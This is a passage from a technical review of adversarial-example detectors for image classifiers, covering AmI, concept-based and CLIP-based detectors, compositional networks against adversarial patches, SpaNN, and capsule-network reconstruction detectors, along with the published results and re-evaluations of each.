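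AmI first identifies the units that respond to each part. For the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto one face and noted which units changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which units changed by no more than the median. A unit that passed both tests responded to the nose and comparatively little to the rest of the face. They repeated the procedure with ten images. Fewer than 20 units per layer qualified for each part, in layers of 64 to 4,096 units.

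These units contained information about the parts. A small classifier that used only their activations was 93.5% to 99% accurate at telling whether a part was present in test images from the main data set. With the activations of a late layer that researchers often use to describe whole faces, accuracy was 83% to 95.5%.

AmI then runs a second copy of the face recognition network. The copy has the same weights, but AmI raises the activations of the part units and lowers large activations of other units. If v is the activation of a part unit, its new value is

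v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−x/β))v

Here x measures how far v lies above a minimum value, in standard deviations, and β controls the extra increase. For a unit with x = 3, AmI multiplies the activation by about 1.20 at the published setting of β = 60, and by about 1.60 at β = 5. AmI flags the image if the original network and the altered copy identify different people.

AmI detected an average of 94% of attacked images across seven kinds of attack, including adversarial patches and patterned glasses. Its false positive rate was 9.91%. Tao and colleagues compared it with feature squeezing, a method that reduces an image's range of colors and smooths it, then checks whether the prediction changes. Feature squeezing detected 55% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 23.32%.

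One experiment by Tao and colleagues raises doubts about the role of the parts. When they left out the units for the nose, detection rates barely changed for most attacks, but the false positive rate rose to 27.41%. They took the stable detection rates as a sign of robustness. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that almost any large disturbance of the network changes the label of an attacked image. Repeating the test with randomly chosen units would help show which explanation is right.

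### The re-evaluation of AmI

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concluded that it is not. AmI's detection rate fell to 0% on untargeted attacks, below its false positive rate on normal images. These attacks did not take the defense into account, and Carlini expected one that did to succeed just as often with much less effort.

The original evaluation also lacked a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. AmI's developers told Carlini privately that they meant it to withstand changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, about a third of the limit in most other work. An attack may fail because the defense works or because someone applied the attack badly, and a high detection rate alone can't show which. Carlini urged researchers to find out why attacks fail before calling a defense effective.

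Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objected that Carlini had counted only images that fooled both copies of the network in the same way. This objection is fair for average detection rates, but an attacker needs only one image that gets through. Ma and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the original results was more damaging to AmI. With β = 60, they detected far fewer attacks than Tao and colleagues had reported, and could match the published figures only by choosing a new β for each type of attack.

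| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first label as target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next label as target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first label as target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next label as target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| One-step perturbation | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Repeated small steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose β this way, and a low β can produce many false positives. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, found that at β = 5, AmI caught the attacks that had defeated it at β = 60. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the original network had identified correctly, or 92%. Ma and Ye count these alarms as false positives, although the images also came from the attack procedure and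 are not ordinary photographs. Because AmI flagged nearly all of these images too, catching the attacks at β = 5 is little evidence that it can distinguish them from correctly identified ones.

AmI's results varied with the operating system and the software that ran the network. Ma and Ye suggest that differences between versions of the face recognition model could explain part of the variation.

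### Sensitivity to concepts

*Interpretable adversarial example detection via high-level concept activation vector* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later detector that also examines what a prediction depends on, but finds its concepts automatically. The method cuts normal images of each class into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, such as the frame and tires of a minibus. It then trains a linear classifier for each concept to separate a layer's activations for that concept from its activations for random images. The concept activation vector, v_C, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups.

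If f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h_k for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class k, the sensitivity of that score to concept C is

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v_C

A positive value means that moving the activations slightly toward the concept would raise the score. For a normal photograph of a banana, the most influential concepts showed the banana, but after an attack they showed the background. Li and colleagues trained a linear detector for each class to recognize such changes.

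The detector was tested on GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet-34 against eight kinds of attack, using 100 ImageNet classes with 800 normal and 800 attacked images per class. Average accuracy was 97.9%, 95.6% and 98.0% for the three networks, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest accuracy for any class was 88.1%. On GoogLeNet, the detector was perfect for Siberian huskies and weakest for stingrays, at 89.4%. Attacks changed all five of the most influential concepts for huskies, but only one for stingrays. The detector therefore has its own version of the overlap problem, because it is less accurate when an attack leaves most of the influential concepts the same.

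The high averages need a large qualification because the detector's training data included all eight attacks in the test. Li and colleagues did not test the detector against an unfamiliar attack or an attacker who knew about it. Their attackers had full access to the classifier but did not try to keep the concept sensitivities normal.

The experiment may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each class's detector seems to have compared normal and attacked images of that class, using that class's concepts. For a banana labeled "slug", this means measuring how the "slug" score depends on banana concepts. In practice, the detector would have only the label "slug" to determine which concepts to use, so it would have no reason to use the banana concepts.

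Both AmI and this detector use activations from the network under attack, so the attack may also change the activations they check. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, a forum post, illustrates this risk with simple classifiers that detect concepts from a network's activations. An image of a lemon should activate the concept "ovaloid", but after an attack the classifiers can detect concepts that belong to the false class instead.

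A detector can also check for uncertainty instead of contradiction. *Concept-SAE* (2025) treats each concept score as a probability and measures the entropy of the scores, which is highest when the probabilities are close to one half. Entropy was higher for attacked images in each layer tested, but it was also higher for ordinary mistakes. The reported detection results cover only FGSM, a one-step attack. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses the order in which concepts respond to an image to help catch ordinary misclassifications.

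### Prompts instead of parts

Vision-language models remove much of the work of labeling parts. A model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained so that matching images and descriptions get similar embeddings (lists of numbers). A designer can test for a new concept by writing a short description, or prompt, and measuring how similar its embedding is to the image's. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) presents a detector that learns the normal pattern of these similarities from clean images. It needs no examples of attacks and no information about the classifier it protects.

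Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, developed a more elaborate version to detect attacks on CLIP-style models themselves. They used 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. Their detector computes 43 numbers from an image's similarities to these prompts. Some describe the average, spread and highest similarity in each category. Others measure whether prompts with related meanings have similar scores, or how far the strongest categories depart from their normal pattern in clean images. Two measure how much the model's responses change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast.

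A small network then classifies the 43 numbers as normal or attacked. The predicted class is not among them, so the detector does not check whether the label fits the image. This avoids the overlap problem in one sense, because an attack that gets a dog labeled "cat" may still disturb the pattern of similarities. But the detector also can't use direct contradictions between parts and label, such as wheels in an image labeled "bird".

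Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three CLIP-style models on three collections of images. When they trained and tested a detector on the same attack, the AUC ranged from 0.910 to nearly 1. When they trained it only on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998, so the detector transfers fairly well to attacks it has not seen. The work on concept activation vectors did not include such a test.

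The prompts account for only part of this performance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the category measurements alone detected 74.1% of PGD attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the two stability measurements raised this to 88.25%, and the full set of measurements reached 92.85%. The stability measurements resemble feature squeezing more than a comparison of concepts. They also require the model to process three altered copies of each image, which helps explain why the full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a check of the model's confidence.

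That simpler check uses only the model's confidence, which is the probability of the most likely class. It did worse than the 43 measurements in every test on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another ten-class collection. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, its AUC was higher in 6 of 15 comparisons. For one model and the Carlini–Wagner attack, confidence had an AUC of 0.995 and the response profile had 0.917.

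This work includes attacks that take the detector into account, which the tests of UnMask and the concept activation vectors did not. Under these attacks, the AUC fell to between 0.769 and 0.824 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.814 and 0.860 on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances between embeddings did worse, with average AUCs of 0.648 to 0.752 under attacks tailored to each of them. An AUC of 0.769 means that the detector rates a random normal image as more suspicious than a random attacked one almost a quarter of the time, though Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the remaining performance as substantial.

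## Can expected part positions expose an adversarial patch?

UnMask doesn't use the positions of an object's parts, but a compositional convolutional network, or CompNet, does. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He and colleagues designed it to recognize partly hidden objects. An adversarial patch also hides part of an object and usually shows something that doesn't belong there, so a template of what normally appears at each position could help find the patch.

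### How a CompNet scores an image

A CompNet keeps the early layers of an ordinary classifier, such as VGG-16, and replaces the final layers with a probability model of the activations. At each position i in one layer's activation maps, the activations of all the units form a feature vector fᵢ, which describes a small region of the image. The CompNet scales every feature vector to length 1, which keeps only its direction.

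Training begins by grouping the feature vectors from all training images into clusters. Each cluster k has a center μₖ, also of length 1, and a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

p(fᵢ | k) = exp(σ μₖ · fᵢ) / Z(σ)

The product μₖ · fᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The number σ controls how fast the probability falls as the angle between them grows, and Z(σ) makes the total probability 1. Kortylewski, He and colleagues set σ to 30 for every cluster, so Z(σ) cancels whenever the model compares two explanations of the same vector.

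The clusters act as rough part detectors, even though the training images have no part labels. Image regions in the same cluster tend to look alike, and some clusters correspond to the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus. In a longer article with the same main title, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) checked this with Network Dissection. The cluster signals matched vehicle parts such as doors more often than the original units did, and irrelevant matches such as "pot" and "cap" disappeared.

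For each class y and position i, the CompNet then learns a weight αᵢₖ for each cluster, which describes how strongly that cluster normally appears there:

p(fᵢ | y) = Σₖ αᵢₖ p(fᵢ | k)

The weights at each position sum to 1, and together they form a template of the object. A car template, for example, has tires near the bottom. Because the layout changes with the viewpoint, each class has four templates, and the CompNet uses the one that fits best. Training sorted cars, bicycles and buses quite cleanly by viewing direction, but airplanes less cleanly, probably because airplanes turn and tilt in more ways.

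An outlier model competes with the template at every position. It uses the same clusters, but its weights βₖ are the same everywhere in the image, so it has no spatial structure:

p(fᵢ | outlier) = Σₖ βₖ p(fᵢ | k)

These weights come from photographs that contain none of the objects to be recognized. In practice there are five outlier models, some better suited to plain regions and others to textured ones, and the best-fitting one competes. If q is the prior probability that something hides a given position, the score for class y is

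s(y) = Σᵢ max{log[(1 − q) p(fᵢ | y)], log[q p(fᵢ | outlier)]}

Each position is assigned to whichever explanation has the larger value, the template or the outlier. The occlusion score is the outlier's value minus the template's, so a positive score marks the position as covered by something in front of the object (an occluder).

Without the outlier model, −s(y) would be a version of the anomaly score A(x), with feature vectors in place of named parts. The outlier model limits how much any one position can count against a class. At each position it affects, a patch on a car can lower the contribution to the "car" score only to the outlier model's value, while the other positions still support the correct label. This limit helps classification but makes the total score less sensitive to a patch, so a detector would do better to use the map of occlusion scores.

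Unlike the springs of pictorial structures, the template doesn't compare parts with one another, so it can accept two parts that are each in a plausible place but never occur together. It also needs the object to be roughly centered, whereas springs allow the whole object to shift. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of poor centering when they used CompNets to locate vehicles. Average precision on fully visible vehicles was 74.2% with candidate boxes from a standard network and 91.7% when the CompNet searched for the center and corners itself.

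### One position, worked through

Suppose a window is likely at a certain position in a template for a car seen from the side, and the model has only three clusters: windows, wheels and leaves. The template's weights for them are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and the outlier model's weights are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The prior q is 0.2. These figures are invented, but σ is 30, as in the real model.

Let each feature vector have a similarity of 0.9 to the cluster it matches and 0.7 to the other two. The matching cluster is then e^(30 × 0.2), or about 403, times as likely as either of the others, whose likelihood can be set to 1. If the position shows a wheel, the two explanations have these values:

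template: 0.8 × (0.90 × 1 + 0.01 × 403 + 0.09 × 1) ≈ 4.0

outlier: 0.2 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 403 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 8.2

The outlier model has the larger value, and the occlusion score is log(8.2 / 4.0), or about 0.7.

| What the position shows | Template | Outlier | Occlusion score | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's window | 290.6 | 8.2 | −3.6 | Object |
| A patch with a picture of a wheel | 4.0 | 8.2 | 0.7 | Occluder |
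| A branch in front of the car | 29.8 | 64.6 | 0.8 | Occluder |

The same picture of a wheel would score −3.6 and pass as part of the car at a position where the template's weights for wheels and windows were reversed. A window patch would also pass at the original position. The branch is harmless but scores slightly higher than the wheel patch.

### How well CompNets resist patches

In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) attacked a CompNet trained without adversarial patches. For comparison, they also attacked two VGG-16 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained on patched images. The CompNet used an ordinary VGG-16 for its early layers. The images came from PASCAL3D+, which had also supplied the vehicle images for the earlier CompNet experiments.

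The patches came from two attacks, Texture PatchAttack and Sparse-RS. Texture PatchAttack has a dictionary of textures for each class and learns by trial and error which piece of texture to paste onto an image, and where. Sparse-RS searches at random for both the patch's position and its pixel values. Both are black-box attacks, which here means that they use the model's outputs but don't need its parameters. Together, the patches on an image covered at most 10% of it, however many there were.

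| Model | Accuracy without attack | Texture PatchAttack, 1 patch | 4 patches | 8 patches | Sparse-RS, 1 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 95.7% | 75.4% |
| CompNet | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 49.2% | 18.0% |

The last four columns show how often untargeted attacks succeeded on images the model had classified correctly. A single patch from Texture PatchAttack fooled the CompNet less than a quarter as often as it fooled the adversarially trained network, and the CompNet lost almost no accuracy on normal images. When the attack pasted pictures of wheels onto one vehicle, the CompNet assigned them to the outlier model, as in the worked example. Targeted attacks were harder for every model. With one patch, Sparse-RS made the CompNet output the attacker's chosen label on 5.8% of images, compared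 with 84.7% for VGG-16.

The CompNet's advantage shrank as the attack was spread over more patches. Dividing the same area among eight patches raised the success rate to 49.2%, perhaps because more positions then lie near a patch's edge, where its features mix with the object's. Larger patches also succeeded more often. A single patch from Texture PatchAttack succeeded on 2.7% of images when it could cover 1% of the image, and on 71.8% when it could cover half.

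Two details of the experiment may have favored the CompNet. The adversarially trained network was trained on weaker attacks than those in the test, because training on the stronger ones would have taken too much computation. Cosgrove and colleagues also describe one texture dictionary per data set, not one per model, so the textures may have suited ordinary networks better. With one patch, Sparse-RS, which has no dictionary and adjusts the patch to each image, was more than twice as successful against the CompNet as the texture-dictionary attack.

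Neither attack used the CompNet's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the scores. An attacker with access to them could search for a patch that fits another class's template at the covered positions. This would be a harder test, but passing it still wouldn't provide the guarantee that certified defenses give for patches up to a stated size.

### Similar classes and small details

The CompNet did much worse on German traffic signs, where its accuracy without an attack was 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16. Speed limit signs have the same shape and colors and differ only in the digits. The clusters had learned parts that all these signs share. Shared parts also made it hard for UnMask to tell dogs from cats.

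Cosgrove and colleagues made the parts more specific by retraining the early layers, a step they call part-based finetuning. A simple classifier predicts the class from each feature vector separately, and the most confident prediction anywhere in the image counts as the answer. This trains the network to produce features that identify a class by themselves. After finetuning, new clusters emerged for "30" and "70".

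They also tried a combination in which VGG-16 classifies the image first and the CompNet takes over only when VGG-16's confidence is below a threshold. The version with a threshold of 0.99 also lowered VGG-16's confidence on every image, so the CompNet classified more of the images. Each attack in the table used one patch covering at most 1% of the image. The last two columns show the accuracy without an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

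| Model | Accuracy without attack | Texture PatchAttack success | Sparse-RS success | Accuracy under Texture PatchAttack | Accuracy under Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.2% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 95.5% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| CompNet | 61.7% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 47.1% | 34.6% |
| CompNet, finetuned | 75.9% | 40.6% | 64.2% | 45.1% | 27.2% |
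| Finetuned, with VGG-16, threshold 0.99 | 85.1% | 36.4% | 66.0% | 54.1% | 28.9% |
| Finetuned, with VGG-16, threshold 0.95 | 93.0% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 33.1% | 22.5% |

Finetuning made the CompNet more accurate on normal signs but less accurate under both attacks. Cosgrove and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as slight, but the attacks' success rates rose by 17 and 20 percentage points. The version with 93.0% accuracy nearly matched VGG-16 on normal signs, but Sparse-RS fooled it almost as often as it fooled the adversarially trained network. This is likely because the CompNet isn't consulted when a patch makes VGG-16 confidently wrong.

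Some attacks on traffic signs succeeded even though the CompNet had located the patch. The patch covered the detail that distinguished one sign from another, so ignoring the patched area left too little evidence to identify the sign. In these cases, a warning would have been more useful than a guessed label.

### Ignoring a patch is not the same as reporting it

The CompNet experiments measured whether the network still labeled attacked images correctly. They did not test a rule for flagging images, so there is no false positive rate to compare with UnMask's. Cosgrove and colleagues showed that occlusion scores can locate the patch within an attacked image, which is easier than deciding whether an image contains a patch. They suggest that a system could answer "uncertain" whenever much of the object seems hidden, but they didn't test this.

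Such a rule would need a carefully chosen threshold, because normal images also contain positions with high occlusion scores. The outlier model often accounts for the background around an object and any detail that doesn't fit the template. Ordinary occlusion is a more basic problem. For the original CompNet experiments, Kortylewski, He and colleagues collected 1,147 test photographs of vehicles with 20% to 80% of the object hidden, usually by people, plants or other vehicles. A rule sensitive enough to detect a patch covering 10% of the image would probably flag most of these photographs.

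The outlier model can't tell an adversarial patch from an ordinary obstruction, because its weights describe what random scenery looks like. A sticker, a pedestrian and a branch can all fit it better than they fit the model of the car. This makes CompNets good at their original task of recognizing partly hidden objects. When ordinary objects hid 60% to 80% of a vehicle, the version built on VGG-16's fourth block of layers was 88.1% accurate, compared with 62.2% for VGG-16 itself. To identify an attack, a detector would need further evidence, such as a sharp change in the predicted label when the detector covers the suspicious region.

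How well a model locates an occluder also depends on the features it uses. In *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that their first version, which recorded each part only as present or absent at each position, recognized partly hidden objects well but located the occluder poorly. The von Mises–Fisher clusters improved both. They later found that CompNets built on ResNeXt, a more powerful network than VGG-16, classified partly hidden objects most accurately, but those built on VGG-16 located the occluders better. This is probably because a stronger network's features change less when something covers the object, so they contain less evidence of the occluder. Features from earlier layers also located occluders more accurately, so the best network for a detector might not be the one a designer would choose for classification.

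### Looking for the patch itself

Recent patch detectors look for regions with unusual activations or textures and don't model an object's parts. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) relies on the observation that patches tend to produce dense areas of high activation in a network's first convolutional layer. Earlier detectors counted an activation as high if it exceeded a fixed threshold, which an attacker could learn to stay below.

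SpaNN uses 20 thresholds instead, from 0 to 95% of the highest activation in the image. At each threshold, it marks the positions that reach it and groups neighboring marks into clusters. It then records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster. A small network classifies the image from how these four numbers change as the threshold rises. Because it uses only the first layer, SpaNN has no information about whether a marked region contains a wheel or a window.

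Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50 and on the INRIA Person collection for YOLOv2, a network that locates objects. They compared it with four other detectors. Themis looks for dense areas of high activation and checks whether covering one changes the prediction. Jedi does something similar for areas with irregular pixels, and NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches. Object Seeker covers one part of the image at a time and looks for objects that the network had missed. It works only with networks that locate objects, so it has no results for ImageNet. The table gives the share of all images, normal and attacked, that SpaNN, Themis, Jedi and NAPGuard classified correctly. Object Seeker classified 67.42% correctly on the INRIA test in the last row.

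| Test | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 patch, attack succeeded | 96.66% | 97.66% | 89.07% | 69.82% |
| ImageNet, 1 patch, attack failed | 96.35% | 59.20% | 49.81% | 69.00% |
| ImageNet, 4 patches, attack succeeded | 97.33% | 57.79% | 80.01% | 88.70% |
| INRIA, 1 patch, attack succeeded | 90.15% | 87.88% | 68.94% | 65.91% |

SpaNN was trained only on images with one patch but detected attacks with four patches just as well. It also caught patches that had failed to change the prediction. Themis and Jedi mostly missed these because covering such a patch doesn't change the prediction either. But accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so if half the images are normal, a detector with 96.66% accuracy could have a false positive rate as high as 6.68%.

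Unlike the CompNet experiments, this study included an attacker with access to the detector. The adaptive attack minimized a weighted sum of its usual objective and SpaNN's detection score, and the researchers trained five patches at each of seven weights. As the weight on avoiding detection increased, the attack's effectiveness at hiding people from YOLOv2 fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. This is encouraging, but the test covered only single patches on one collection of images. Thresholding and clustering also don't provide the gradients that such an attack normally follows, so the strength of the test depends on how well the attack worked around this.

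### Patches that a detector has not seen

A detector trained on known patches may just memorize their appearance. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *The Unseen Adversaries* with ten patch designs applied to photographs from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They extracted features from each photograph with VGG-16 or a ViT and trained standard classifiers to separate normal images from patched ones.

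When detectors were tested on the same patch they were trained on, the best accuracy was 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. When they were trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best accuracy fell to 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. VGG-16 features worked best when the patch was the same, but ViT features worked best on unseen patches. With VGG-16 features and one of the better classifiers, average accuracy on unseen patches in ImageNet ranged from 57% to 74%, depending on the training patch.

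Adding ordinary image noise, which the detectors were not trained on, lowered their accuracy on unseen patches by another 5 to 6 percentage points. The noise also made the patches more effective. One kind reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on patched images from 29.78% to 3.40%. Kumar and Agarwal used existing patches and did not optimize them to evade the detectors, so an informed attacker might evade them more often.

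SpaNN transferred better in its own tests, which used different patches and networks. Its 90.15% on INRIA was for a patch with a natural-looking picture of a princess, which was absent from the training data. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version without any patches, using normal images and random numbers that stood in for attacks. With 20 thresholds, this version was 93.78% accurate on single patches in ImageNet, compared with 96.62% for the standard one. On Pascal VOC, another collection for object detection, its accuracy on the princess patch was 71.74%. Both versions need retraining for each new network and collection of images, so "unseen" here refers only to the attacks.

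*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not learn from patches. It splits the image into fine and coarse detail, marks regions where the detail is unusually strong, and blurs them before an adversarially trained network detects people. Against attacks designed to defeat the method, average precision was 21.73% better than with earlier defenses. The method also covers adversarial clothing, whose pattern extends over a whole garment. A CompNet would probably struggle with such clothing, since little of the body would remain to match the template. But an ordinary shirt with a bold print can also have strong detail, so the spectral method has a problem similar to the one with branches and pedestrians.

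Some effective patches have no strange texture. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes attacks on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. An ordinary, unoptimized picture of a robot gripper reduced the robot's success rate to 30.4% in one setting and 4.4% in another. With an optimized patch, the success rates in the same settings were 46.8% and 26.0%. A detector trained on the model's activations in the presence of the gripper picture helped raise success to 46.4% and 33.6%.

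A patch that pictures a gripper looks like a real part in the wrong place, so a template of expected part positions could in principle flag it even though a search for odd textures would not. CompNets would need some adaptation because their templates assume a centered object seen from one of a few directions, whereas a robot's gripper moves around the image as it works.

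## Do networks built from parts and wholes detect attacks better?

The templates in a CompNet tie each part to a position in the image, so they work poorly when an object is off-center. Capsule networks avoid this problem by having each part predict the position of the whole object. Their labels also depend on the parts, whereas UnMask compares a finished label with parts that a separate network has found. Some newer classifiers also base the label on parts, by first outlining an object's parts and then classifying the object from the outlines. An attacker must then change the part signals to change the label. This could make attacks harder, but a successful attack may leave no contradiction between the parts and the label.

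### How parts vote for a whole

A capsule outputs a vector instead of the single number that an ordinary unit outputs. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents the probability that a part or object is present. Its direction represents the pose, which includes position, size and orientation. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the standard design, CapsNet, in 2017.

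Each part capsule uᵢ predicts the pose of every whole j that it might belong to. This prediction, called a vote, is the product of uᵢ and a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ, which describes how the part normally fits into the whole. The network multiplies each vote by a weight cᵢⱼ and adds up the results:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The sum of the votes is longest when they all point in the same direction, because votes in different directions partly cancel. The network then shrinks the sum to a length below 1. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) sets the new length to 1 − e^(−‖sⱼ‖), where ‖sⱼ‖ is the original length of the sum. A whole is therefore strongly active only if enough votes agree.

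A procedure called routing by agreement sets the weights. Each part has a total weight of 1, which is split among the possible wholes. In the simplest case, the split starts out equal. The network then computes the dot product of each vote with the resulting whole capsule, which is positive when the two point in similar directions. It adds this dot product to a running score and recomputes the weights from the exponentials of the scores. After a few rounds, most of a part's weight goes to the whole that its vote fits best.

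In an invented example, two eyes and a mouth each cast a vote of length 2 for a face. The only other possible whole is a clock, which receives votes of length 0. Because there are two possible wholes, each vote for the face starts with a weight of 0.5.

| Votes of left eye, right eye and mouth | First sum | Length of face capsule | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree: (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
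| Mouth disagrees: (2, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.632 | 0.931 | 0.976 |
| All scatter: (2, 0), (−1, 1.73), (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mouth above the eyes would resemble the second row, because its position implies a different pose for the face. At first, the face capsule is much shorter than it is for an ordinary face. Routing then lowers the mouth's weight from 0.5 to 0.04, which makes the capsule almost as long as an ordinary face's. This helps the network recognize a face despite one bad part signal, much as the outlier model helps a CompNet. It also hides the evidence that a structural check needs, so a detector would have to examine the votes that routing has down-weighted.

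### Rebuilding the image from the winning capsule

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, used the winning capsule instead of the votes. Their detector sets the capsules for all other classes to zero and passes the result to a second network, r, which tries to rebuild the image. If v is the capsule for the predicted class ŷ, the reconstruction error is

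d(x) = ‖r(v) − x‖

The detector flags an image if the distance between the image and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold. If an attack makes the network label a handwritten 4 as "0", the reconstruction tends to look like a 0 and to differ from the input in many pixels. Qin and colleagues set the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on normal validation images.

The distance measures how well the image fits its label. It does not directly measure whether the parts agree. Like the anomaly score A(x), it depends on the predicted class, but it compares pixels instead of parts. The method doesn't require capsules. Qin and colleagues built a similar detector from an ordinary convolutional network. They divided a late layer into one group of units per class and rebuilt the image from the predicted class's group.

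They tested both on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). In the white-box tests, the attacker had full access to the model and its parameters. The main measure was the undetected rate, the share of attempted attacks that both change the label and escape detection.

Standard attacks, which ignore the detector, often escaped detection on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but rarely on MNIST. Untargeted PGD changed the capsule network's label on 99% of MNIST images, but the detector caught all of those images. PGD's undetected rate was 51% on Fashion-MNIST and 68% on SVHN. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the rate was 19% on MNIST, 68% on Fashion-MNIST and 94% on SVHN. The capsule network usually did better than the convolutional network with grouped units. An exception was PGD on Fashion-MNIST, where the convolutional network's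 undetected rate was 24%.

The detector also responded to changes that involved no attacker. Simulated fog made the capsule network mislabel 83.7% of MNIST digits, and the detector flagged all of these errors.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

Qin and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access who tried to change the label while keeping the reconstruction error low. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) repeated this kind of test and added an attack on the capsules' votes. They suspected that routing obscures the gradients that an attack on the final output needs. The table shows undetected rates for the capsule network under untargeted PGD, with a false positive rate of 5% throughout.

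| Images | Ignores detector (Qin and colleagues) | Targets detector (Qin and colleagues) | Targets detector (Gu, Wu and Tresp) | Targets detector and votes (Gu, Wu and Tresp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 37.9% | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51% | 75.5% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| SVHN | 68% | 97.5% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

In Qin and colleagues' test on SVHN, the detector flagged 5% of normal images but only 1.4% of the label-changing attacks made by an informed attacker.

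The increase on MNIST from 37.9% to 67.1% is only partly due to the attack on votes. The capsule network of Gu, Wu and Tresp already had an undetected rate of 57.8% without that attack. Their network also missed 33.1% of PGD attacks that ignored the detector, while Qin and colleagues' version missed none, so the two experiments must differ in some other way.

Targeting the votes did remove the capsule network's advantage on Fashion-MNIST. In Qin and colleagues' test, the undetected rate was 75.5% for the capsule network and 86.0% for the convolutional network with grouped units. In the later study, the rates were 86.1% for the capsule network and 81.2% for the convolutional one.

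Attackers with less access did much worse. In Qin and colleagues' black-box tests, the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its parameters, and designed the attack on a substitute network. Even when the attack took the detector into account, the undetected rate on MNIST was 2.4% for the capsule network and 24.9% for the convolutional one.

Undetected rates may overstate how often detection fails, because some attacks on capsule networks changed what the image appeared to show. When Qin and colleagues tried to make the network classify SVHN digits as "0", many of the successful images also looked like a 0 to people, so the network's label was arguably correct. Attacks were also easier between classes that look alike. For example, it was easier to turn a shirt into a T-shirt than a bag into a sweater. The two studies show examples of attack images that resemble the target class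 but don't report how many there were.

The vote attack also weakened the case that capsule networks classify attacked images more accurately than ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% and that of a capsule network to 17.3%. The vote attack reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83%. After adversarial training, the capsule network was 43.65% accurate under the vote attack, while ResNet-18 was 43.91% accurate under PGD.

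### Do trained capsules represent parts?

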